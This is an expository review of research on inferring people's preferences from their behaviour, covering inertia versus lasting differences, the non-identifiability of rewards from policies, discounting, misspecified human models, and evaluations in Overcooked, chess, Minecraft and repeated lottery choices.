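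Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each person has an urn of red and black balls, draws one each period and puts it back, and a red ball means that the event happens. If all the urns are identical and never change, a person's record doesn't help forecast their next draw, just as a Boltzmann chooser's past choices don't help once the reward is known. If the urns differ but never change, the record is evidence of which urn a person has. Under inertia, the urns start out identical and every red draw adds more red balls. If chance swaps some of the balls each period, regardless of what the person drew, the record still helps, but old draws count for less than recent ones. This is one way to represent drift.

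The urn in the previous section, which gained a ball of whichever kind the commuter drew, gave exactly the same forecasts as a settled policy. Heckman's urn for inertia differs because only red draws add a ball. Suppose it starts with one ball of each colour and gains one red ball after each red draw. Red followed by black then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while black followed by red has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An urn with fixed contents gives both orders the same probability, so enough records can distinguish the two urns. Whether data can separate inertia from lasting differences therefore depends on the form of inertia the analyst assumes.

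Lasting differences between people look like inertia to an analyst who ignores them. Suppose a town has equal numbers of the A regulars and B regulars from the opening section, and nobody's choice today depends on yesterday's. As in that section's forecast, 82 percent of those who took A yesterday take it today, against 18 percent of the rest. An analyst who thinks all commuters are alike would conclude that taking A once raises the chance of taking it again by 64 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. Heckman's remedy is to follow each person over time and give each one a separate baseline in the regression. He shows that a pooled regression, which lacks these baselines, gets other estimates wrong too. If having children keeps women out of work, for example, it understates that effect.

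The remedy needs an assumption about how the hidden differences change over time. In Heckman's data on married women, they faded over the years instead of staying fixed. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* describes a similar later dispute, in which Hyslop found in 1999 that lasting differences mattered much less once he let the hidden influences on employment carry over from one period to the next.

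Even cleanly separating inertia from Heckman's lasting differences would not isolate what people want, because those differences include anything unmeasured that persists. One commuter's love of the park is such a difference, and so is another's false belief that B takes half an hour. Ruling out inertia does not show which of the two explains a commuter's choice.

### One policy, many explanations

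Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that many different combinations of preferences and decision-making can explain the same behaviour. They assume that a person always does the same thing in a given situation, and that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer tries to split this complete pattern of behaviour, called a policy, into a reward function and a decision procedure that turns reward functions into policies. A pair fits if applying the procedure to the reward function yields the observed policy.

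Every reward function fits, because there is always a procedure that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. For a commuter who takes A every day, three of the fitting pairs are:

- She values nothing, and her procedure is to take A regardless. This is pure habit.
- She values whatever she actually does at 1 and everything else at 0, and her procedure picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
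- She values whatever she actually does at −1 and everything else at 0, and her procedure picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The third pair is the second with both parts reversed. Reversing the sign of any reward function, and reversing the procedure to match, leaves the behaviour unchanged. An assistant that picked the wrong one of the two reward functions would work against the person as hard as it could.

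When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

1. Running the procedure on the reward yields the policy. A program for any fitting pair, plus one short instruction, is therefore a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
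2. Given the policy, a programmer can write each of the three pairs above in a few more lines. They are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing a pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple.
4. A realistic account of a person also has to describe their biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore more complicated than the three pairs.

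The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could deliberately design a language in which the true pair is short. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. The case against simplicity does not depend on the fourth step, because the third alone leaves the observer unable to choose between a reward and its opposite.

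Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and be playing the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both explain the call. Watching her on other nights would help in practice, but only because we already assume a good deal about how people pursue their aims.

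Greater consistency does not help identify a person's reward function, because the proof already assumes perfect consistency. An observer can perfectly predict a commuter who never varies, as long as her circumstances stay within what the observer has seen, but her record still fits every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to another of Hume's arguments, that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

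### What extra assumptions buy

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share "normative assumptions" that we did not learn from observation, and they see finding a minimal set of them as the way forward.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assuming that a person uses the same decision procedure in similar tasks. This limits the possibilities but does not rule out the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks and can learn the person's biases there.

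They tested both on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted, each with and without random noise. The score was the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function. Averaged over all demonstrators, it was 67 percent when the observer assumed they were optimal and 80 percent when the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality. Learning the biases from tasks with known rewards raised it to 90 percent, and learning them under the assumption of near-optimality gave 86 percent. When the researchers dropped that assumption and supplied no known rewards, the score fell to 3 percent, so the impossibility result matters in practice, at least in these grids.

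Learning also introduced errors, because the neural network that stood in for the decision procedure planned only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, it scored 87 percent, while an exact calculation scored 98. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain. Their results across all the demonstrators are more favourable to learning, since the exact calculation averaged only 72 percent. They also thought it likely that real people have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the first assumption.

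Another reply is to watch the person in several environments. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues showed that this narrows down the reward for people who follow the maximum causal entropy model. The new town is a small example. But this approach depends on knowing the person's decision procedure. A commuter whose reward and procedure are both reversed makes the same choice in every town as a commuter with neither reversed, so observing them in more towns can't distinguish them.

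### The rewards that one policy allows

Suppose the observer does know the procedure, and it is the maximum causal entropy model. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set out exactly which rewards then remain. Two reward functions r and r′ produce the same policy if and only if, for some function c that gives each situation a number,

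r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ · (expected value of c in the next situation),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose route A leads past a café and the commuter always stops there, and γ is 0.9. Perhaps she gets nothing from the walk and 10 from the coffee one step later, which is worth 9 when she sets out. Or perhaps she gets 9 from the walk and nothing from the coffee. Setting c to −10 at the café and 0 elsewhere turns the first reward function into the second, so her record can never decide between them. If the café closes and she walks straight on to work, the first predicts that A loses its appeal and the second that nothing changes.

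One reward function in the set is the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. For the Boltzmann commuter these logarithms are −1.41, −0.41 and −2.41, which have the same gaps as 1, 2 and 0. The same formula works for any policy that gives every action some chance, so under this model a steady habit always looks like a preference. Suppose a commuter cares only about speed but habitually takes A on 90 percent of mornings and each other route on 5 percent. The logarithms are −0.11, −3.00 and −3.00. This puts A above B by 2.9 units, or about 14 minutes, although she would rather save the five minutes.

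The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, as long as the world works as it did when the data were collected, every reward function in the set gives the same difference in value between any two policies. To choose a single reward function, economists add a convention, such as giving one reference action a reward of zero in every situation. This convention does not come from the data, though it may be sensible where there is a natural "do nothing" option.

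Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can favour different actions when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who must act in a new environment without further data. Picking any reward function that fits is risky, and guarding against the worst one can be too cautious, so they prefer to average. They show that giving equal weight to every reward function within fixed limits favours some policies over others before anyone has observed anything. Their alternative weighting removes that bias and gives an average with a simple formula. This is a reasonable way to decide under ignorance, but it adds no information about the person. Similarly, the forecast of 0.68 in the new town depends partly on the observer's initial 0.1 for scenery.

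Observing more people can shrink the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, even when observing the same person for longer cannot. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators who share one reward function, and state in advance how far from optimal each may be. Suppose one commuter always takes A, and we are sure that she loses no more than five minutes by doing so. Then B is at most five minutes better than A. If another always takes B and loses no more than one minute, A is at most one minute better than B. Together they confine the difference to a six-minute range, and another thousand mornings from either would not narrow it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set never grows as demonstrators are added, and that it must shrink when a new demonstrator does things nobody did before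 and has a tight enough limit on the loss. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy methods, which tend to assign high reward to whatever people do often, stay wrong by a fixed amount while their own method finds the right set.

The stated limits play the same role as the near-optimality assumption did for Shah and colleagues, and they must come from a source other than the behaviour. The method also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so it suits a shared task better than a question of taste.

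### Steady behaviour from preferences that reverse

Behaviour can be regular even when the preferences behind it change over time. Most reward inference uses exponential discounting, which applies the same discount factor at every step. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 on the day she joins, which is better than going home. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

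Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting under which preferences never reverse merely because time passes. Someone whose preferences do reverse might join a gym every January, intending to exercise, and never exercise. Her behaviour is consistent from year to year, but an observer who assumes exponential discounting will have to conclude that she enjoys buying memberships or that she makes a mistake every year.

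Reversals also make it unclear what a person will do, because that depends on whether she foresees them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model both cases. In their example, a naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent with similar tastes foresees this and takes a longer route. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness together, and ran it on three trips by one person, who ended up with doughnuts twice and took the longer route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because only someone avoiding temptation has much reason to make the detour. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

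Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent also chose the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so this is weak evidence of a majority. It is evidence only about how people interpret others, because the traveller was a drawing and had no real tastes to check against. Using the word "prefers" also involves an assumption. Evans and colleagues mean the reward before discounting, which favours what a person wants when planning lunch over what the same person wants at the shop window. Many would agree with that choice, but it is the sort of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. In Evans and colleagues' example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to stop, a forecaster could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

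Procrastination is just as hard to interpret. Researchers have assumed that students who set themselves early deadlines know they procrastinate. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) casts doubt on this, using a common simplified model in which people discount everything after the present by an extra, fixed proportion. If the payoff from doing the task varies randomly and independently from day to day, such a person will never pay for an earlier deadline, even though they procrastinate. So the students either have other preferences or expect their circumstances to change. A poor choice also doesn't always show whether the person foresaw it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes a two-step problem in which naive and sophisticated agents make the same mistake for different reasons.

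Skalse and Abate prove that if people discount future rewards in any way other than exponentially, even a complete record of their policy and a correct model of how they decide will generally not determine which policy is best for them. Under the exponential model in the previous section, however, all reward functions consistent with a person's behaviour gave the same ranking of policies in a familiar environment.

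### Errors in the model of the person

Nobody has a correct model of how people decide, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures that error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one. It proves that the distortion can be large even when the error is tiny, if actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are exactly those recorded, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

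The proof alters the person's policy only at the precise actions in the record, which real people are unlikely to do. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Seen as a function of the reward's parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must form a dome that curves everywhere by at least some amount c, greater than zero. They then prove that, on average over possible records,

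(squared error in the inferred reward) ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the person and the model).

With c at 0.5, an average divergence of 0.01 keeps the expected squared error below 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so modelling people more accurately can improve estimates of what they want.

The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by assuming the wrong discount factor. With three actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 30, whereas a model that gives each action a probability of one third never diverges from anyone's behaviour by more than 1.1. The experiments are more informative. In small grids and in the game Lunar Lander, with simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model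 of the person did. The researchers then recorded ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. That is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and merging the ten players into one policy hides anything that one player did consistently and the others did not.

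*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person is biased in some other way harms reward inference "tremendously", both in randomly generated problems and in a driving simulation. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which is weak when the model is far off. In many cases, identifying the right type of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. For example, an observer who knows that someone is short-sighted, but not by how much, does far better than one who treats every mistake as random.

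The guarantee does not cover habit. The constant c measures how strongly a person's behaviour responds to their reward. If a commuter would take A whatever she wanted, the response is zero, the dome is flat and the condition fails. Her reward cannot be inferred from her choices, so refining the rest of the model would not improve the estimate.

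## Simulations and game records

Predicting what a person will do next is easier to test than inferring what the person wants, because the record shows whether the prediction was right. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each action the person took, so lower is better. If our commuter takes route A four mornings running, independent Boltzmann choice scores 1.41, because it gives A 24 percent every time. The usual-route model, whose forecast for A climbs from 26 to 90 percent, scores 0.46. Giving each route one third scores 1.10. A model that knows the commuter's reward can therefore do worse than guessing uniformly if she has a habit that the reward doesn't explain.

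### Walkers in a grid

Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the Boltzmann policy distribution on simulated people. Each simulated person walks back and forth across a small grid between an apple tree in one corner and a basket in the opposite corner, going round an obstacle on every trip. Each walker has one usual way round on the outward trip and another on the return. The probability that the walker goes the usual way is called consistency, and it ranges from 0.5 (a random choice on each trip) to 1 (always the usual way).

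The policy model did especially well on the most consistent walkers, and its forecasts settled on the correct side of the obstacle after a few steps. It also beat Boltzmann rationality at a consistency of 0.5, where the walkers have no usual side, because every simulated walker goes straight to the tree and straight back, whatever the consistency value. The policy model's forecasts adjust to this, whereas Boltzmann rationality leaves some chance at each step that the walkers will turn round, however much of their movement has been observed.

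The result at 0.5 reflects a regularity that all the walkers share. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of β, since a Boltzmann model with a larger β would predict fewer reversals. The researchers built the habits into the walkers, so the grid can show that the method detects existing habits but not that people have them.

### Three minutes of Overcooked

For data on real people, Laidlaw and Dragan used games of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues had recorded. In this video game, two players share a kitchen, put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Each game lasted about three minutes, or roughly 1,200 time steps. At each step a player takes one of six actions, and the models had to forecast that action from the game so far. The test covered three kitchen layouts.

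The comparison method was behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy what other people did in the same kitchen. This method needs recordings from each layout, and the researchers also gave it a description of the kitchen that earlier researchers had designed by hand. The policy model used no human recordings in advance. Its sequence model, trained on 50,000 sampled policies, adjusted its forecasts as it observed one player during one game.

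Neither Boltzmann rationality nor a policy trained to play as well as possible with a copy of itself did better than random guessing in any of the three layouts. The policy model came close to the benchmark in all three. A version of the model with separate normal distributions instead of a sequence model did worse, as expected.

The yardstick's network takes only the current situation as input, so it reflects what people in general do there and can't adapt to an individual. The policy model has no data on people in general but does have the individual's last minute or two of play. The similar scores of the two suggest that a known reward plus a short stretch of one person's play is about as useful as a collection of other people's games. A model with both kinds of information might well beat either, so the yardstick's score is not an upper limit.

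For each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan also show one situation that recurs several times in a game, with the player making the same inferior move each time. Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting the better move, while the policy model's predictions shift towards what the player does. The examples were selected, but they show the systematic deviations that the policy model was meant to capture.

### Players who stand still

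Most of the recorded actions are "stay", meaning the player did nothing in that time step. The game has nearly seven steps a second, which is probably faster than most people press keys, so even a busy player will often register as standing still. A model can score well by forecasting "stay" with high probability, but we learn little from it about how anyone plays.

In the appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan remove every step at which the player stayed, and remove "stay" from the models' forecasts. Boltzmann rationality then predicts better, though still worse than both the policy model and behaviour cloning. Much of its error on the full record seems to have come from underestimating how often players stay. The policy model and behaviour cloning have similar cross-entropy overall, but on the remaining actions the policy model's top prediction is correct slightly less often.

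As a second check, the researchers tested whether the reward was needed by training the same kind of sequence model on policies drawn at random, regardless of how well they played. This model appeared to rival both the full policy model and behaviour cloning when "stay" was included, but its predictions were poor once "stay" was removed. An untrained network, updated after every step on the player's own actions, also generally did worse than the policy model. Three minutes of history is therefore useful mainly to an observer who already knows what the player is trying to do.

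The researchers also found that, in every layout, the sequence model predicted better with α at 0.2, which reflects an expectation that people repeat themselves, than with α at 1. They take this as support for the assumption that people are consistent. It is some support, but they tried only two values, and a player who stands still at most steps looks consistent for reasons that have little to do with individual habits.

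Several other details limit what the comparison can establish:

- None of the ablations takes away the player's history while leaving the rest of the policy model alone. The share of the improvement that comes from personal consistency is therefore unknown.
- The researchers used one β for both models. They chose it as the most random setting at which the simulated players still scored well above zero, and did not fit it to the recordings.
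- The policy model gives both players in a kitchen the same hidden numbers, as if two partners always had the same style.
- Cutting the hidden numbers from 1,000 to 100 did not hurt the sequence model, even though no setting of the 100 numbers matched the players as well as the sequence model did. Its success may therefore not come from identifying the player's policy. The researchers say they are not sure why this happens, and suggest that it may simply cope well with unfamiliar behaviour.

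Both models also assume that people are close to optimal most of the time, and Laidlaw and Dragan expect neither to do well for someone who plays very badly.

### Playing with a simulated partner

If past actions help predict a player, they should also help a partner cooperate with that player. Laidlaw and Dragan trained several "robot" players for the same three kitchens. One trained with a behaviour-cloned simulated human, one with a Boltzmann-rational simulated human, and one with a simulated human whose policy was sampled anew from the policy distribution for each game. They then paired each robot with a network trained to imitate a separate set of human recordings, as a stand-in for a real person. Carroll and colleagues had found that results with such a stand-in correlate well with results with real people.

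The robots trained on the Boltzmann model tended to do poorly. Those trained on the policy model did better in all three layouts and came close to the performance of the robot trained on human data, although they did not beat it in the Forced Coordination layout.

Some of the robots trained on the policy model received a summary of the partner's earlier actions, while others saw only the current state of the kitchen. The two kinds performed about equally, which is surprising if consistency matters, since a robot with a memory could have adapted to its partner's habits. The researchers suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train. Training a memory from scratch had not worked, so they had to feed in the internal state of an already trained sequence model.

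The stand-in partner may be another reason, because a network that copies many people and can't remember its own past will blend their habits. Suppose half the recorded players always go left round a counter and the other half always go right. The network learns to go left half the time, choosing afresh on each lap. Remembering the last lap would help a robot playing with any of the real players, but not one playing with this network. Games of about a minute also leave little time for memory to help.

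*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares recorded players with learned copies of them on two measures, the share of soups a player delivers and the share of onions they put in the pot. The copies did not cover the range of the real players' behaviour, and the paper concludes that tests with learned human models can't compare methods comprehensively.

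### Later tests with real partners

Later work on Overcooked has relied more on real people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) treats play with real people as the gold standard, and its researchers recruited 80 players online. Like the policy distribution, their partner model uses a hidden vector to determine how the partner plays, but the researchers can tune it on a small amount of human data, so the range of partners need not come from the reward alone.

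*CooT* (2025) bears most directly on memory. Its agent uses records of earlier games with the same partner to adjust its play, and its coordination improved steadily as it had more games to use. In a study where 36 people each played 32 rounds in one layout, participants often remarked that the agent got better at working with them. This result differs from the 2022 one, but here the partners were people, who have habits of their own, and the agent's evidence built up over several games instead of within one.

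*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests an agent that predicts its human partner's behaviour and uses the prediction to choose its own action. The full agent had a higher average score than two cut-down versions in all five layouts, and most of the differences were statistically significant. When a soup is ready, for example, an agent that expects its partner to deliver it can start on the next onions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on knowing the partner's personal history, because most people would deliver a finished soup.

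Records of a single short game can also miss changes in how people play. In the Overcooked studies that *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports, pairs of people scored better from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. People paired with an AI partner came to deliver a larger share of the soups, although the team's total did not change. A policy inferred from the first three minutes would have been out of date by the later games. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) allows for such changes with an agent that infers which of several strategies its partner is following. It tests the agent by swapping in a partner with a different strategy halfway through a game.

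### Chess players and their mistakes

Chess records, unlike the Overcooked recordings, include thousands of games by the same person, and the players' objective is still known. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of typical players at a given level. For each of 400 players on the website Lichess, they then trained Maia further on that person's games and tested the resulting personal model on games it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of moves that each kind of model predicted exactly.

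| Games by the player | Best model for the player's level | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

A player's own history added four to five points on average. The gain was similar on held-out games from a later month, so it did not come only from mixing old and new games. With 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the general one, probably because it fitted chance patterns in a small sample.

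The scores leave out the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides, because players repeat their openings. By the thirtieth move, only 0.02 percent of positions had occurred in the training games, yet the personal models kept their advantage. This is better evidence than Overcooked provides that people act in similar ways in similar situations. The policy distribution's formula would not by itself imply that a player's style in one position extends to an unrelated one.

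The personal models can also identify players. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked which of the 400 personal models best predicted the moves, and it was the right player's model 98 percent of the time. Using only the moves after the thirtieth, the method was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for random guessing. Using only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, raised the success rate slightly, from 98.3 to 98.9 percent. Random mistakes would not help identify a player. Since nearly every player wants to win, most of these repeated mistakes are unlikely to reflect preferences, which makes them one of the clearest cases of systematic deviation in recorded behaviour.

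For the main group, the researchers chose players with at least 20,000 games and ratings that had varied little. They are probably more settled in their play than beginners or occasional players. For players with shorter records, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, cut the history that a personal model needs to about 20 games. Their method finds the well-documented players whose style is closest to the newcomer's and adjusts from there. The share of exact predictions rose from 51.4 to 53.2 percent with 20 games and to 53.7 percent with 500, so most of the gain came from the first 20 games.

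That method works much like a prior over policies, except that the candidates come from real players instead of from a reward function. This may explain why 20 games are enough when 1,000 were too few for the earlier method. Tang and colleagues also point out that a player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so accuracy is unlikely to approach 100 percent, however long the record.

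### Builders in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the player for training the Minecraft helper described in the opening section. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. Two of the models used only the reward, one point for each correct block and minus one for each wrong one. The first was trained in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the second planned ahead with a search method taken from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Three models imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning, a method called piKL. The table shows the cross-entropy of four of the eight models for people building alone.

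| Model of the player | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Planning with the reward only | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

A score of 12.23 means that the Boltzmann-like model typically gave the player's actual action a probability of about one in 200,000. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, so giving them all equal probability would have scored better, at about 9.9. The imitation model typically gave the actual action a probability of about 15 percent. It built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The combination of imitation and planning kept pace with the real players.

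When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the part of the imitation model that remembers earlier steps, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. When they withheld the player's previous action, it rose to 2.40. They offer two reasons why memory helps. An individual's next action may depend on more than the current situation, and a model with memory can also infer what kind of player it is observing, such as a skilled or an unskilled one. Only the second reason involves something like a lasting policy. The previous action may help mostly because someone who is walking forward or laying a row of blocks tends to carry on, which is consistency over seconds.

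The researchers trained one helper with each of the eight models of the player and tested it with all the other models. Plain imitation predicted real players most accurately, slightly ahead of the combined models, but the helpers trained with the combined models did best. Those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. Training a good helper requires a model that both acts like a person and gets the house built, so cross-entropy, which measures only how well a model predicts players, is not enough for choosing one.

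### From forecasts to rewards

In all these games the observer knew the aim in advance, whether it was delivering soup, winning at chess or completing a displayed house. The tests show that people deviate from that aim in repeated, predictable ways, but not that a model of those deviations can recover an unknown aim. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that it should. If Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, they write, it can't lead to the correct reward when only the behaviour is known, and a better model of behaviour should lead to better estimates of the reward. They left this to future work.

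No study published up to December 2026 appears to have inferred rewards using the Boltzmann policy distribution. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. Computing the distribution for one Overcooked kitchen and one reward function took 50 million training steps (500 rounds of 100,000). Inferring the reward would mean repeating this for every candidate, or training one network that covers them all. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that an observer who doesn't know the reward could first estimate it by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in other environments, but that would bring back the assumption of random slips that their model was meant to replace.

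In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) calls the policy distribution a line of research that could be very useful "if successful", but lets β vary with the situation instead. This can represent a person who is careful at junctions and careless elsewhere, but not one who prefers the same worse action every time, since no β makes a worse action more likely than a better one. Schwarzer and colleagues list the policy distribution among the models of behaviour their method does not use. The method scored close to the best possible on the simulated grids that Shah and colleagues had used.

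Work from 2026 still often starts from Boltzmann rationality. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, generates its expert demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the person change, but in one of their models the person's estimates approach the true reward, and each choice is Boltzmann-rational given the current estimate. That model can't represent lasting mistakes, because the errors shrink on average over time.

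In the most closely related work, *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that each person has a typical limit on how far ahead they plan, and they estimate that limit together with the reward. They tested their model on five simulated agents, with planning depths from 1 to 20 steps, in mazes with five exits of different value. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the next moves, against 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. The remaining errors seem to have come from the inferred rewards. This was an easy test, because the simulated agents followed the same model that the researchers fitted to the data.

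The advantage shrank with human data. For chess, Jacob and colleagues first used about six million moves to learn how good each position is, then estimated planning limits for groups of players, so they did not infer the reward and the limits together. Their model predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for the best existing alternative. The estimated limits made sense, since stronger players and players with more time on the clock seemed to plan further.

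The commuter example shows what inverting a policy-level model would involve. Suppose again that she has taken A on four mornings, and that the observer started with a probability of 0.1 that she values scenery. If one morning's reward determines how likely she is to adopt each usual route, the usual-route model raises that probability to 0.24, the same as if she had chosen freely once and repeated the choice since. A hundred more mornings on A would not raise it further. If the discounted reward of all future mornings determines how likely she is to adopt each route, the same four mornings raise the probability above 0.999, because hardly anyone who cared only about speed would settle into a slower route for good.

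The two calculations differ only in β, which in the policy model measures how strongly reward influences the choice of a habit. As with the ordinary Boltzmann rule, an observer can't determine β from her own record. The observer would have to estimate it from people whose reward is already known, and games like Overcooked are one of the few sources of such records.

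## Retests and long-run panels

The argument from consistency also has to hold outside games, for people whose aims nobody knows. Researchers have retested such people after gaps of a few seconds to twenty years.

### The same lottery again

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, paid 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries. A roll of a four-sided die determined how many tokens each lottery paid, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. In one pair, one lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the remaining two. Each of the ten pairs came up four times, scattered among the others, and the students did not know that pairs would recur. Later, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, which the students knew from the instructions. Only one of these choices,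 picked at random, counted for payment, so the students could not reduce their risk by spreading bets over the repetitions.

Ninety percent of the students answered inconsistently at least once when the repetitions were scattered, and 71 percent did so even when the same pair came up three times in a row.

Nearly all the switching happened on four "hard" pairs, where neither lottery was clearly better. This fits poorly with Boltzmann rationality, under which people switch most when the options are close in value. Nobody switched when choosing between 98 and 103 tokens for certain, but 45 percent of the students switched on a hard pair whose average payments differed by 5.5 tokens, nearly the same gap. If the reward is the average payment, a β of about 0.27 gives the 45 percent on the hard pair, but it also implies that about 49 percent should have switched between the two certain payments.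 Agranov and Ortoleva also tried reward functions that allow for each student's dislike of risk, and the gap in value still explained little of the switching.

A student might switch answers because her tastes fluctuate, because she makes a mistake, or because she prefers a mix of the options. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that fluctuating tastes and mistakes should not lead a student to change her answer within seconds when she knows the question is the same. Yet 61 percent of the students switched in both parts of the session. Most of those who switched on consecutive repetitions said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge. And 29 percent of all the students gave up a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them.

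The explanation changes the reward estimate. Suppose a student takes lottery X twice and lottery Y once. An observer who assumes slips concludes that she rates X a little higher. If she mixed on purpose, she prefers the mixture to either lottery alone, which no pair of rewards for X and Y can express. As Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to randomise. The explanation also changes the forecast. A student who has decided to take each lottery at least once in three announced rounds is certain to take Y after taking X twice, but an observer who read the two Xs as a habit would predict X.

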